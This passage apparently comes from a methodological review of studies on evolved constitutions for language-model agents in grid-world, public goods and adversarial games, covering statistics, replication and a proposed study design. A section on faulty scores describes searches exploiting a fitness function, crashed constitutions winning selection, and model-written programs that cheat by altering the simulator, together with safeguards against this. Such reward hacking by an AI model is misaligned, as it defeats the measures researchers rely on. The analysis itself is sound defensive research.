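The appendix lists fewer messages for HHH agents and more productive work, which makes up 30% to 40% of their actions depending on the stage of the game. By these figures, they had about 64 productive turns instead of 45 and completed 4.7 percentage points of the projects for every ten of those turns, compared with 6.2 points for agents with the evolved rules. If the appendix is right, the evolved rules also made each productive turn more useful, which fits Kumar and colleagues' idea that predictable agents coordinate better. Logs of the individual games could show which figures are right.

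Even with these caveats, the HHH rules were probably worse than the evolved ones, because the gap is large and doesn't depend on the exact standard deviations. But the comparison covers only two sets of rules, and nobody had tuned the HHH rules to the game.

### How much do the later studies add?

The follow-up compared the evolved grid-world rules with two new controls, rules chosen by vote and no constitution, and the evolved rules again performed better than both. This makes it much less likely that the first result came from a faulty batch of games.

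It isn't an independent replication, however, because all three of its authors also worked on the first study. They reused that study's language model and winning rules in a closely related simulator, so an undocumented feature of the software could have affected both studies.

Niranjani and colleagues don't make clear how they chose the other winners. They write that each published constitution had the highest average score across the ten test games. If they picked it from several candidates this way, its score is slightly too high. But the seed they list for each constitution is also the seed of its best or joint-best test game, so they may only be identifying that game.

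This uncertainty makes little difference to the main results. In the main public goods comparison, the worst game under the evolved rules scored 0.089 higher than the best game without a constitution. In trading, the evolved rules didn't clearly help, and that result would be even more telling if they were chosen as the best of several candidates. The search used seed 42, which is also one of the test seeds, but leaving that game out lowers the average trading score by only 0.003 and leaves the public goods average at 0.472.

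Some of the smaller differences are less secure. Niranjani and colleagues made 18 comparisons, and they note that a strict correction for this would require *p* below 0.0028. The evolved rules' lead over voted rules meets that threshold in both the grid-world and the public goods game. So does the finding that they do worse than voted rules when the multiplier is 0.75. The finding that they also do worse than having no constitution at that multiplier narrowly misses the threshold (*p* = 0.003), although the researchers count it as passing. The researchers also write that, at all three multipliers, voted rules beat having no constitution with *p* below 0.025, but their table gives 0.037 at 0.75.

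*Constitutional Arms Races* tests the same seven rules against an opponent. The researchers gave the rules to a team of three on a larger grid without an Overseer, and evolved rules for a rival team over 30 generations. The rival always scored lower, by 0.27 on average and by 0.079 at its closest. This could mean the original rules are hard to beat.

A simple 20-line program written by hand did much better. It told each rival to approach the nearest opponent and attack, and it eliminated the whole team by turn 8. The contest wasn't equal, because the program could apparently tell teammates from opponents, while the game hid this from the language-model agents. Still, the result shows that the constitution may have gone undefeated for 30 generations more because the search was weak than because the constitution was strong. The researchers don't claim that it is robust in general.

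### Can a search exploit a faulty score?

A search keeps whatever raises the score, even if the researchers didn't mean to reward it. In *Constitutional Arms Races*, the researchers first scored each team only on its own results and expected the rival to turn hostile. Instead, it gathered resources for its own projects, raising its score from 0.483 to a peak of 0.602. The two teams' scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.088), whereas in a real contest one team's gain should be the other's loss. The researchers then scored each team on its lead over the other, which did produce a contest.

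The search worked correctly in this case, because hostility gave no advantage. The researchers found the problem by checking whether the teams' results moved in opposite directions, as they would if the game worked as intended. Watching the score rise would not have revealed it.

Failed runs can also earn rewards by accident. The language model sometimes wrote constitutions with code errors, and games with these constitutions recorded zero for both teams. In one public goods search, the rival's fitness was one minus the other team's score. A crash would therefore earn a perfect 1 if the software applied that formula, while working constitutions earned about 0.8. Broken constitutions did sometimes win selection, and all their descendants failed too. The search lost nine of its 30 generations this way. The researchers have since added a check that rejects broken code before the search builds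 on it.

Candidate programs with access to the game's internal data can exploit the simulator more directly, like the cheating programs that Gallego asked a model to write for Cleanup. Scoring candidates on more measures doesn't reliably prevent this, because changing the game itself can improve several measures at once. Gallego lists better protections, such as giving programs a read-only view of the game, running them in a separate process, and checking that the game's state hasn't changed unexpectedly.

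Written rules are safer in this respect because agents can normally affect the game only through its permitted actions. But in the constitution searches, the model writes the rules inside a Python file that the evaluation software runs, so the file needs the same precautions as any other untrusted program.

The rival in the public goods search scored 0.823 in the first generation, although the stated formula allows no more than 0.8. This is more likely a reporting mistake or an undocumented change to the score than an exploit. An automatic check of each result against the theoretical maximum would have caught it immediately.

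### What would a convincing comparison look like?

A good test would compare four ways of writing a constitution:

1. An evolutionary search, which builds on its best earlier attempts.
2. Independent attempts, where a model writes 90 constitutions without seeing any results and the researchers keep the best one.
3. Human experts who know the game, watch some matches and revise their rules.
4. A single attempt by a strong model that knows the scoring formula.

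The first three methods would each get 180 practice games, the number Kumar and colleagues used in a full search. The fourth would get none, to show how much practice helps. The researchers would repeat every method ten times, with a different expert each time for the third.

Agents would then play 30 games under each of the 40 resulting constitutions: ten on new maps, ten in an altered version of the game, and ten with a different language model. The alterations should be large enough to matter, such as a much bigger grid. In the public goods game, they should include multipliers at which contributing destroys value.

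Before comparing methods, the researchers should average each constitution's ten games into one number. Each method then has ten results, one per repetition. Treating its hundred games as separate results would make the comparison look far more certain than it is, because games under the same constitution aren't independent evidence about the method.

If repeated searches vary as much as the five published ones did, ten repetitions would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 0.17 between two methods, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 30. Searches that all use the same settings may vary less and so need fewer repetitions.

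At the rate Kumar and colleagues report, all the practice and test games for ten repetitions would cost about $1,800 to $3,700, plus the experts' time, though the second language model might cost more or less. That is a small budget for a study whose main claim is about the search method.

The researchers should also run the rule-removal test on the winning constitution. They should publish the simulator, the seeds and the log of every game so that another team could repeat the comparison. With those files, anyone could check in a few minutes how many units an agent gathers in one turn.
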